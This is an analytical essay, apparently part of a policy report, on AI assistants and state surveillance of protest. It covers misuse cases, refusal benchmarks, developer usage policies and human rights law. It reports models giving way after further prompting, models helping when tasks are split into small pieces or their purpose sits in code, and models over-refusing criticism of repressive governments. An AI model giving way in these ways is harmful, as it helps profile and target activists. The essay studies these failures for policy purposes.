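In the second case, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which are the same details a traffic planner needs. Anthropic treats requests of this kind as the most serious part of the case because the bureau was profiling activists and seemed to be scouting locations for an operation.

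In the third operation, a police academy student asked Claude to produce a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included intercepting petitioners, coercive questioning and close monitoring of people's movements. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were uneven across the three operations, and that in one, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

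Another Chinese operation, probably run by a contractor for government clients, fed Claude 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity and wrote briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement action. The Bolivian roadblock system scored headlines similarly.

In other cases, Claude mainly wrote software or analysed data. Two linked Iranian units had it build surveillance software, and one of them also used it to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling but complied with many of their requests for software. In Mali, a single consultant used it to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers.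 The finished platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. One Chinese religious affairs unit replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Cheaper surveillance can still increase repression, since governments seem to prevent more protest when they can afford to. Klein also told Axios that some users moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement became too much trouble.

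The published cases don't establish that officials use Claude for monitoring and ChatGPT for paperwork, because the companies chose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Most of its cases are also newer than the ChatGPT cases, from a time when assistants could run long tasks by themselves. Anthropic's government-linked surveillance cases come from China, Iran and Mali. A police force elsewhere that pays for an assistant and uses it to watch protesters might never appear in a report about "threat actors".

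### How often assistants comply

Case reports cannot show how often an assistant refuses, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar requests the assistant received. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 585 requests for political harm, 98 of them about surveillance. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. The table gives the share of surveillance requests that each model fulfilled when nobody tried to trick it.

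| Model | Can anyone download it? | Surveillance requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 10% |
| GPT-4o | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek 7B | Yes | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 36% |

All five downloadable models complied more often than the three commercial ones. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is the model named in the code for the Qianyue tool. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can also alter it until it stops refusing, and Pandey and colleagues found that this kind of tampering worked almost every time. (Their combined scores for all seven kinds of harm look unreliable, since Mistral's is lower than its score for any single kind.)

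These models are now old, and the requests were unusually easy to recognise as harmful because Pandey and colleagues excluded any that might have an innocent purpose. They would have excluded a request for next week's protest risk in a district, so Claude Sonnet 4's 94% refusal rate is very weak evidence of how it would have handled one.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested 55 plain requests, including some that could be ordinary technical work, on the version of ChatGPT that new visitors get without logging in. The tests ran between March and May 2026. One person read every answer and judged that 33 of the 55 (60%) gave substantive guidance. ChatGPT helped with six of seven requests about physical surveillance infrastructure and all four that combined several kinds of surveillance. It helped with only four of 11 about disinformation and censorship, and two of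 seven about automated systems that act with little human review. Fewer than half of the answers mentioned any legal or ethical concern.

The figure is far above GPT-4o's 16%. The most likely explanation is the choice of requests, although the model was different too. The scoring method does not explain the gap, because Hussain also applied the classifier that Pandey and colleagues had used, and it counted 57% of the answers to plain requests as compliant. Cities lawfully install cameras, so some of the 33 answers may have been help that a developer would be willing to give.

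The 60% figure is also not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain wanted to see what kinds of help ChatGPT might give, and so developed the requests by trying them out on it and adjusting them. The study ran each request once and tested one product, whose exact version OpenAI does not disclose.

### Openly stated purposes and hidden ones

How AI assistants respond depends a lot on how openly a request states its purpose. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios, each at six levels of difficulty. The easiest level was a blunt request for something authoritarian. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of these blunt requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

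At the hardest level, each model received a routine programming task in a project whose other files made its authoritarian purpose clear. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 declined to build a system for disrupting protests and identifying organisers by their faces, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rare refusal when asked to improve code meant to identify political dissidents and target them for disruption.

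Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgement. But the result agrees with the disclosed cases, in which ChatGPT debugged the code of a protest monitor and Claude wrote software for Iranian units whose profiling requests it had refused. Claude also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user in Anthropic's report, but its safeguards worked less well when that user split the work into small tasks.

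GPT-5.4's refusal of every blunt request is therefore compatible with ChatGPT's help on 33 of Hussain's 55 requests. Most assistants would probably provide an event forecast, because a request for one normally states no harmful purpose and names nobody. If a user then asked for code to rank the accounts that had announced the march, a refusal would depend on the model recognizing the code's purpose, the task on which these models did worst.

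Hall also gives the case against expecting models to refuse. The same words can describe repression or ordinary administration, depending on facts the model doesn't have, and a model that refused everything suspicious would be useless to most public bodies. Refusals can also hinder critics of repressive governments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as other governments.

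### Stated attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour

Asking a model for its views on authoritarian rule would take less work than testing it on hundreds of tasks. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) examined whether the answers predict how models handle such tasks. The researchers gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes in people, along with 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects, such as drafting a policy statement.

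When the models could answer the questionnaires in their own words, they took the authoritarian side in 15% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. In the realistic tasks, no model endorsed authoritarian views in more than 7.7% of its answers. Multiple-choice answers to the questionnaires did not predict which models would endorse such views more often in the tasks. The correlation was 0.01, although with only 14 models compared, the true figure could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.61. Answers in the models' own words were a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.65, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

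The study measured political writing, not help with surveillance, so its low rates don't show that models would handle Hall's programming tasks well. Models in AuAu behaved better than their questionnaire answers suggested, while the models in Hall's test that refused every blunt request behaved worse when the purpose was in the code. A developer who wants to know how a model treats requests from a security service has to test it on the kind of work such a service would request.

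Such tests should include the instructions that an organisation can add when it builds a service on a model. Einwiller and colleagues used such instructions to tell the models to promote authoritarian views secretly, and in the realistic tasks all but Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 then promoted those views much more often. Users in the real cases gave comparable instructions. For example, the contractor that fed Claude foreign news told it to act as a senior public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government.

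### Few tests involve protest forecasts

None of these measurements shows how assistants respond to an ordinary request to forecast protest. The closest result is a single answer in Hussain's study. Asked plainly about suppressing protest, ChatGPT said it could not help with profiling or suppressing dissidents, but then described how models could use past protests, travel patterns, online sentiment and live surveillance to forecast where demonstrations might emerge. The description was general, and published research on EMBERS is more informative. But anyone who classified answers by their opening sentence would have counted this one as a refusal.

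A direct test would send the same forecasting question several times, changing only who is asking and why. The asker could be a mediator, a traffic office, a police force, or unspecified. The test would also need a second message asking for the organisers' names, because stopping at the first answer could miss the most dangerous part of the exchange. The police academy student obtained a list of ten people only after Claude had refused the first request.

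## What usage policies and law already say

A developer may also have a document, separate from its usage policy, that guides how the model should respond. Some governments negotiate contracts with their own terms. Human rights law limits what a state may do with a forecast, whichever model produced it.

### Five current policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024. On 1 April 2025, Microsoft issued version 2.0 of its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which businesses must follow when they use AI services through Microsoft. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is undated, but Meta released Llama 4, which anyone can download, in April 2025.

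| Developer | Surveillance and tracking | Predictive policing | Civic participation | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking a person without consent, live or from stored data | Prohibited by name, as a form of tracking a person | No discouraging political participation through deception or intimidation | Tailored contracts |
| OpenAI | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling with private or sensitive information | No predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile | No interfering with human rights; no "demobilization activities" | Security, police and intelligence uses need approval |
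| Google | No tracking or monitoring people without consent | No rule | No misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive | No specific exception, but a general one for public benefit |
| Microsoft | No unlawful surveillance; no ongoing surveillance without consent | No predicting crime solely from a profile; no harmful predictive profiling of people or groups | No deceptive content about civic participation | Some exceptions for police, courts and officials |
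| Meta | No collecting or inferring private information without a legal right | No rule | No rule | No exception in the policy |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have rules that clearly cover suppressing a protest. OpenAI's is broader because it prohibits any use that interferes with human rights, which include peaceful assembly. OpenAI's policy does not define its phrase "demobilization activities". The phrase appears next to campaigning and election interference, so it probably refers to discouraging voters, but it could also cover a campaign to keep people away from a march. Anthropic's rule applies only to uses that involve deception or intimidation. Arresting organisers the night before a march would presumably count as intimidation, but quietly closing a square to keep protesters out might not.

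### Testing the policies on two requests

None of the five developers prohibits an aid agency from asking an AI assistant for the chance of large protests in a country next month. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly allows aggregated or anonymised analysis that does not serve a prohibited purpose, and a national forecast does not track individuals.

It is less clear whether police may request the same forecast by district. "Predictive policing" commonly includes maps of where crime is likely, but Anthropic gives it as an example of tracking a person without consent. A police map of likely riots could therefore count as prohibited predictive policing or as permitted aggregated analysis. If police also ask where to send arrest teams, the request is easier to classify, because Anthropic prohibits using Claude to suggest decisions to arrest or detain people.

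Under OpenAI's policy, whether a government body needs approval depends on its purpose. A food agency can request a national forecast of unrest without approval, but an interior ministry that wants it for law enforcement or national security needs approval first. The policy does not define a national security purpose, so it is unclear whether a foreign ministry's crisis unit, such as the one behind Germany's PREVIEW, needs approval. The approval rule is a useful check on police, but it could also delay an early-warning team that works for a security ministry.

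Now suppose the user asks for a list of people likely to organise protests.

| Developer | Country-level forecast | List of likely organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed | Prohibited, unless a government contract permits it |
| OpenAI | Allowed, but security uses need approval | Prohibited in most cases |
| Google | Allowed | Prohibited if it involves monitoring people |
| Microsoft | Allowed | Probably prohibited, with possible exceptions for officials |
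| Meta | Allowed | Depends on local law |

Anthropic's policy covers the list most directly, because it prohibits tracking people through their online activity, communications or associations without their consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, points out that the November version newly stresses data collected earlier, so analysing old chat logs to follow individuals is treated like following them live. A police force would therefore still break the rule if it downloaded posts first and used them to track people later without their consent.

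OpenAI prohibits classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which should rule out a ranking of likely organisers. It also prohibits monitoring or profiling people through their private or sensitive information. Combining many public calls to march reveals a person's politics, even though a user could argue that a single call is neither private nor sensitive.

Google prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent. This clearly covers monitoring activists' accounts daily, but may not cover a single search for names in public posts. Google can make an exception where it judges that large public benefits outweigh the harm. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the 2024 revision added exceptions for uses such as journalism and education but no new rules.

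Microsoft's code of conduct prohibits predictive profiling that leads to harmful treatment of people or groups. Because the rule covers groups, it could also apply to an event forecast if a government used a district's riot risk as a reason to mistreat the minority living there. But the code lets police and other officials infer sensitive information about people without their consent, if they act lawfully and under judicial oversight in a country with a fair and independent judiciary. It does not specify who decides whether a judiciary meets that standard.

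Meta's rule is the weakest because it lets users collect sensitive information about people if the law gives them the right, and a government that wants this information can usually pass such a law. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes the policy binding on anyone who uses the model. But Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, so the Qianyue protest monitor could apparently run on an older Llama model without Meta noticing.

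These rules are also awkward to apply to mediators, who may need to know who speaks for the protesters so they can invite those people to talks. A list made for that purpose could look the same as a list made for arrests. Anthropic's rule against compiling dossiers applies only when the aim is to harass, surveil or harm the people in them, but its rule against tracking has no such condition.

### How Anthropic's rules on policing changed

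Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) named predictive policing and barred businesses from gathering information on "an individual or group" to track or target them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied the rule to every user but covered only tracking "a person". Police often want to follow a union or a student movement rather than any one member. Under the current wording, a weekly summary of a student union's posts might count as aggregated analysis, but a list of the union's members would not.

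The 2024 version also prohibited any official police use, with exceptions for office work and for analysing data to find missing people or for related purposes. Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (August 2025) that such exceptions had made it hard to tell what was permitted. It therefore rewrote the law enforcement section, and stated that the rewrite did not change what was allowed or prohibited.

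Anthropic's current policy no longer bans police use in general. It prohibits specific purposes and any police application that violates or impairs people's liberty or rights. Read literally, it is more permissive of event forecasts than the 2024 text. Under that text, a police traffic unit that wanted a turnout estimate for a march would have needed one of two exceptions, and neither clearly applied. Today it would not need an exception. Anthropic may be right that nothing changed in practice if it never enforced the old ban against such uses, but outsiders can compare only the texts.

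Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of the November changes as clarifications and says they draw partly on new patterns of surveillance misuse the company had seen over the past year.

### What the models are meant to refuse

A usage policy gives a developer grounds to close an account, usually after the misuse has happened. Developers also try to influence a model's answers by writing documents that describe how it should behave and using them in training.

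Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have needed to seize power. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to shoot at peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks, and whether the action is open or concealed.

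OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that its models should never facilitate. It also commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes. Under a more practical rule, the model should refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available somewhere online. This rule might have applied if ChatGPT had found the names of the Mongolian petition's organisers, depending on how public the organisers already were.

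Both documents are clear about openly repressive requests but give much less guidance on ordinary ones. A request to forecast next week's protest risk in a district contains no sign of persecution, and Claude cannot check whether the office asking is accountable to a court. In Hall's tests, the models refused to help with surveillance far less often when only the surrounding code showed its purpose, so a model may not recognise when a principle applies, even if the principle is well written.

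### Contracts for governments

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company sign contracts with some governments that adapt its restrictions to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The company must first judge that the contract and its safeguards adequately limit the harm. The policy has included this clause since at least June 2024.

Anthropic also said that month that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to work. The restrictions on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and weapons remained in place.

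There is a good case for the exception, because a warning that gives diplomats time to act is early warning in the humanitarian sense. But its protection depends on the word "foreign". An agency that may not list protest organisers at home could request a list of organisers abroad and call it foreign intelligence. Those people cannot vote the agency's government out, and the agency might pass their names to an allied government that wants to arrest them. Anthropic has not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they rule this out.

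Under its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI gives priority to democracies but may also work with allies that do not fit that description well. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. It also rules out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people. Arresting the organisers of a lawful march would break these rules, even if the government had approval to use the model.

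OpenAI's definition covers only a government's own population and others within its jurisdiction, so it leaves much the same gap for protesters abroad. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular cases to build up like case law. It promises to share these precedents within the company, so the public may not learn how it handled a request to forecast protest.

Meta's policy for Llama 4 prohibits military use and espionage. In November 2024, however, Meta announced that it would make its Llama models available to US defence and national security agencies.

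### The Pentagon dispute

A contract limits a government only if both sides accept it. In September 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a Semafor report that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the US immigration enforcement agency. Anthropic was then offering Claude to the federal government for $1. OpenAI's policy at the time restricted "unauthorized monitoring", which might have allowed any legal monitoring.

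In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government refused any restrictions. On 27 February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label that can shut a supplier out of federal contracts.

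Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that powerful AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, according to the news site techyes. In protest monitoring, a bus ticket, a group membership and a post about a march can together identify an organiser, even though each reveals little separately.

OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon allows the use of its models for "all lawful purposes", though OpenAI said it had kept some limits, including one on mass domestic surveillance. In early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additions to the contract. The new language, which Townhall quotes, prohibits the system from being "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

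Limits tied to existing law prohibit only what that law prohibits. American officials can lawfully read public posts in many circumstances, so a rule against unlawful surveillance would probably not stop an analyst from compiling announcements of marches. The word "intentionally" also makes a violation harder to prove. But excluding the intelligence agencies is a real restriction, because compliance can be checked without deciding what counts as surveillance.

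Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

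The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A developer needs some of that ability to enforce limits, whether by training the model to refuse certain requests or by cutting off a customer who breaks the rules. If the ruling stands, the US government can treat that ability as a reason to buy from another company.

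Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, but the Pentagon did not have to accept them and had other suppliers. The refusal therefore kept Claude out of work that Anthropic objected to, but did not necessarily prevent that work. A small country's interior ministry has less bargaining power than the Pentagon, so a developer's limits will probably constrain it more. The ministry can still use an open model, as some users in Anthropic's misuse cases did.

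### The right of peaceful assembly

International law sets limits on governments, and suppliers cannot waive them. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly. A state may restrict an assembly only if its law allows the restriction and the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for one of a few purposes, such as public safety or protecting other people's rights. Most countries are parties to the covenant. China, whose government is behind many of the surveillance cases described earlier, has signed but not ratified it and so is not bound by it.

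*General comment No. 37*, the UN Human Rights Committee's guidance on the right of peaceful assembly in article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, treats a ban on an assembly as a last resort. When authorities fear that opponents will attack a march, an unspecified risk of violence is not enough to justify stopping it. They need a concrete assessment showing that they could not contain the violence even with a large police deployment. A 60% riot forecast for a district does not meet this standard because it contains no information about what the police could handle, though it could be a good reason to make the assessment.

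The committee accepts that surveillance technology can help to detect threats of violence, but holds that gathering information must never aim to intimidate participants or would-be participants. People keep some right to privacy in public, and monitoring social media to identify participants in peaceful assemblies can violate that right. The committee therefore calls for independent oversight of decisions to collect, share or keep such data. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view of facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*.

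Police may already know the organisers' names, because many countries require advance notice of a march. The committee accepts notice requirements where they help the authorities to facilitate an assembly and protect other people's rights. Receiving an organiser's name to agree a route does not give police permission to put that person on a watch list.

In 2024, the UN special rapporteur on peaceful assembly presented a model protocol for police officers. It treats facilitating a protest as the main job of the police and covers planning, communication with organisers, de-escalation and accountability afterwards. Police could use an event forecast in that planning, for example to decide how many medics to send. The protocol is non-binding guidance, so its effect depends on whether police forces adopt it in their training and orders.

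### Why the EU ban leaves event forecasts largely untouched

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts.

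A forecast that a city has a 70% chance of riots next week does not assess any individual, so the ban does not apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also does not cover predictions about places, unless someone then uses them to score the people who live there. The law enforcement uses that the act classes as high-risk focus on individuals and evidence, and do not include event forecasts.

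The ban also has a surprising gap for lists of people. Suppose police in an EU country use AI to make three lists:

- People likely to loot shops, chosen by their age, friends and personality. The ban covers this, because looting is a crime and the prediction rests only on profiles.
- People who have posted calls to burn a particular building. This is probably lawful under Article 5, because the posts are facts linked to a crime.
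- People likely to organise a peaceful march. The ban on predicting crime does not apply, because organising a peaceful march is generally not a crime.

The people on the third list have done nothing wrong, yet this ban protects them least, so they must rely on other EU law. Police may process data that reveal political opinions only when strictly necessary and with proper safeguards, and Article 5 separately prohibits inferring someone's political opinions from biometric data such as their face. A court might well find the third list unlawful under data protection rules, but only if someone discovers it.

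The act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. This could matter in France, where an intelligence service and the police both try to anticipate unrest. Software that the police use to predict who will riot would have to comply with Article 5, while an intelligence service might argue that the act doesn't cover its use of the same software. If a European company sells a tool to a government elsewhere and nobody uses its output in the EU, the act is unlikely to help the people the tool flags.

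OpenAI and Microsoft both prohibit predicting crime "based solely" on profiling, in language close to the EU act's ban, and Microsoft says it designed its code to align better with rules such as the act. These policies apply a similar rule to customers outside Europe, with the same gap for people who organise lawful protests. For those people, the broader rules on tracking, profiling and human rights matter more than any rule about predicting crime.

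## Which requests to restrict and how to protect early warning

Current policies prohibit most lists of protest organisers but leave it unclear whether police may request a forecast for a district. A developer could write a clearer rule based on a single fact about the request, but each of the six plausible choices gives a bad answer in some common case.

### Six possible dividing lines

A developer could base restrictions on who is asking. OpenAI already does this for hacking requests. In April 2026 it offered a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access. Individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a hardware passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires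 hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Such checks would probably stop a security bureau that posed as a relief charity. They would not stop one that gave its real name, because an interior ministry can prove its identity more easily than almost anyone, and they might exclude a village peace committee that has no papers.

The distinction with the best evidence behind it is between forecasts about people and forecasts about places, since most of the documented harm came from lists of people. A rule based on this distinction would allow a map of likely violence by province but prohibit the software that scored petitioners in Tianjin. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* use the same distinction but acknowledge that it is not always easy to apply.

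Forecasting unrest in a place can depend on identifying particular people. *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* (Compton, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that filters tens of millions of public posts a day down to a few dozen. One of its filters is a classifier trained to recognise the accounts of organisations likely to announce unrest. The system is built to forecast events, but anyone who runs the code can also use it to pick out those accounts.

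A third option is to allow forecasts of violence and refuse forecasts of peaceful assembly. This works well for warnings of mass killing, and it can protect protesters too. *Quantifying social media predictors of violence during the 6 January US Capitol insurrection* mentions the death of Heather Heyer, a peaceful protester, when far-right protesters and counter-protesters clashed in Charlottesville. But an assistant following this rule would refuse to give an ambulance service a turnout estimate for a peaceful march, and it would help a police force that called the same march a riot. Some event data already count a road blockade as a riot.

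AI assistants could instead decide which requests to restrict by the type of data involved. X's *Restricted use cases*, a set of rules for software developers who use the platform's data, allows aggregate analysis that stores no usernames or other personal data. It prohibits inferring a user's political beliefs or trade union membership. Under these rules, a developer could keep a weekly count of posts about bread prices but not a file of who wrote them. However, a count can describe very few people, as when three posts call for a strike at one small factory. X also bars anyone from using its data to track or monitor protests, rallies and community organising meetings, or to send alerts about them.

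Collecting only public posts is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Grill cites a survey in which most social media users did not know that researchers used tweets and thought researchers should ask permission first.

The level of detail in a forecast also matters, because a forecast for one square on Friday could be very useful for planning arrests, while a national forecast for next year is of little use. Oswald (2026) describes a shift in the field from yearly data to detailed, almost immediate digital traces, so more forecasts will be precise enough to help plan arrests. But medics also need to know the square and the hour, as do residents who want to keep away. Coarse forecasts can do harm too, because a government that expects trouble around an anniversary can detain the dissidents it already knows.

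In principle, the user's plans matter most, because they separate the mediator from the police officer with a list. But users can lie about their purpose, leave it out or relabel it. Twitter (now X) called it "absolutely unacceptable" to use its data to track or profile protesters, Silicon UK reported. It later defended Dataminr's alerts to police about planned protests as news alerting, according to NDTV's *Twitter Says Dataminr Monitoring Service Does Not Violate Surveillance Ban*.

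Limiting use to a broad purpose restricts very little. In Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the military may use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions. The officials who authorise those missions therefore largely decide what the limit allows.

### How a street-level forecast can identify an organiser

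Suppose a city has 40 groups that sometimes call protests. A forecast of "a protest in this city next month" could refer to any of them. If the forecast adds that education workers will take part, five groups remain. If it also says the protest will be on a Friday morning outside the regional examinations office, only the union that represents the office's staff fits. The forecast names nobody and may use only public totals, but a police officer can find the name of the union's branch secretary in a minute.

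EMBERS put a date, a city, a group and a reason in every warning. Each detail helps a mediator but also reduces the number of people the warning could be about. A developer should therefore consider the details together, and should also consider how much the assistant adds to what the user could already do.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the training document described in the previous section, suggests a way to do this. Claude should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best single response to all of them. Relevant factors include how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the information is already freely available.

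The calculation below uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 people who send a request, 950 have a good use for the answer, and each of those uses produces 1 unit of benefit. The other 50 work for security services that want to detain organisers, and each round of detentions does 100 units of harm. A district forecast raises the chance of detentions by 5 percentage points, because the security services still do not know whom to detain. A ranked list of organisers raises it by 40 points.

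benefit of answering: 950 × 1 = 950

harm from the forecast: 50 × 100 × 0.05 = 250

harm from the list: 50 × 100 × 0.40 = 2,000

The assistant should give the forecast and refuse the list, even though the same people are asking for both. With these values, the forecast would be worth giving unless about 167 or more of the 1,000 would misuse it, while the list would be worth giving only if fewer than 25 would. Nobody knows the true numbers, but a developer can see that the list requires a much more trustworthy group of users without knowing who any particular user is.

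### Proposed answers to eleven requests

"Allow" in the table means the assistant helps anyone who has not revealed a harmful purpose, so a mediator and a police officer would get the same answer.

| Request | Proposed answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rate this country's risk of mass violence next year | Allow | It is coarse and concerns violence, and similar forecasts are public |
| Estimate the chance of large protests in each province next month | Allow | It helps with relief and travel planning and is too coarse to identify organisers |
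| Summarise what people in this region are protesting about, without names | Allow | A government can respond to a grievance without knowing who raised it |
| Write code that forecasts violence by district from public event data | Allow | This is standard research and needs no records of individuals |
| Estimate turnout for Saturday's announced march and suggest where to put medics | Allow | The organisers have published the time and place |
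| Forecast which districts will have riots this weekend, for a police force | Allow with conditions | It can protect people but could also become a pretext for banning marches |
| Write code that collects posts announcing protests, with no purpose given | Allow with conditions | The code should keep dates and places and discard accounts |
| Forecast unannounced protests by street for the next 48 hours | Allow with conditions | A street and a date can identify a group, so only approved early-warning users should get this |
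| Find people who can speak for the protesters, so that we can invite them to talks | Allow with conditions | The answer should include only people who already act as public spokespeople |
| Rank these accounts by likelihood of organising Friday's march | Refuse | This is person flagging aimed at lawful activity |
| Advise which organisers to detain before the march | Refuse | This is planning preventive repression |

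The two refusals should apply to every customer, including governments with special contracts. If police have evidence that a particular person is planning an attack, they can run an ordinary criminal investigation without ranking people who organise marches.

### Three hard cases

Crowd safety for an announced march is the easiest of the three, since the organisers want people to know when and where to come. If planners allow four people per square metre, a square of 5,000 square metres holds 20,000. If 30,000 are forecast, they need to open another 2,500 square metres or move the stage. An assistant can also work out which exits will be crowded and how many medics to send.

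Calculating which exits stewards most need to keep open could also help police trap a crowd, because those are the exits to block. The assistant should therefore help keep people moving, but decline to plan how to trap them or to identify them by their faces.

A riot forecast for a democratic police force is a harder case. It could protect residents, but most warnings of rare events are false, and the French experience suggests that a force under pressure may want to link its forecasts to files on activists. A reasonable contract would give the force forecasts by district for a few days ahead, with the expected share of false alarms next to each probability. It would bar the force from combining forecasts with records on individuals and from using a forecast as the only ground for banning a march. Every quarter, the force would publish how many warnings it received, how it responded and what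 happened next.

According to Grill, a leaked draft of the EU's AI Act listed predicting "events of social unrest" as a high-risk use, which would have subjected such systems to strong transparency and accountability rules. The official proposal left this use out, but a developer can still put similar duties in its contracts.

Requests for code with no stated purpose are the hardest to judge because programmers seldom explain why they want a function, and an assistant that always demanded a reason would be tiresome to use. The assistant can instead consider what the code would produce. If someone asks for a program that collects posts announcing protests, the assistant could write one that extracts the place and date, counts the posts for each district and deletes account names as they arrive. The program would still be nearly as useful for forecasting events. If the user then asks for the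 names to be restored and linked to phone numbers, they probably want to identify individuals.

A competent programmer could undo this default in a few minutes by restoring the deleted column. Someone could also ask for each function in a separate conversation. Anthropic's constitution says that users may split harmful tasks into innocent-looking pieces, and that Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defence. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across an account's conversations. The assistant should refuse when other files in a project show that its purpose is to find dissidents, but models did this badly in Hall's tests.

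### Conditions for approved early-warning users

Some early-warning teams need more specific forecasts than a developer should give to everyone. For example, a mediator may want to know at which market a fight is likely on Saturday. OpenAI's scheme for security researchers is a possible model for giving such teams special access. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants for identification and details of their professional use, and concedes that these measures will not prevent all misuse. Six conditions would make a similar scheme for early warning harder to abuse.

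Forecasts should cover the largest areas that are still useful for the planned response. A food agency can work with district forecasts, and only a team that sends people to a particular market needs anything finer. The developer can enforce this by fixing the list of areas in the software. If users can draw their own areas, they can get round the limit by subtraction. Suppose one forecast gives 12 expected protests for a province, and another gives nine for the same province without one town. Users can then work out that three are expected in the town without requesting a forecast for it.

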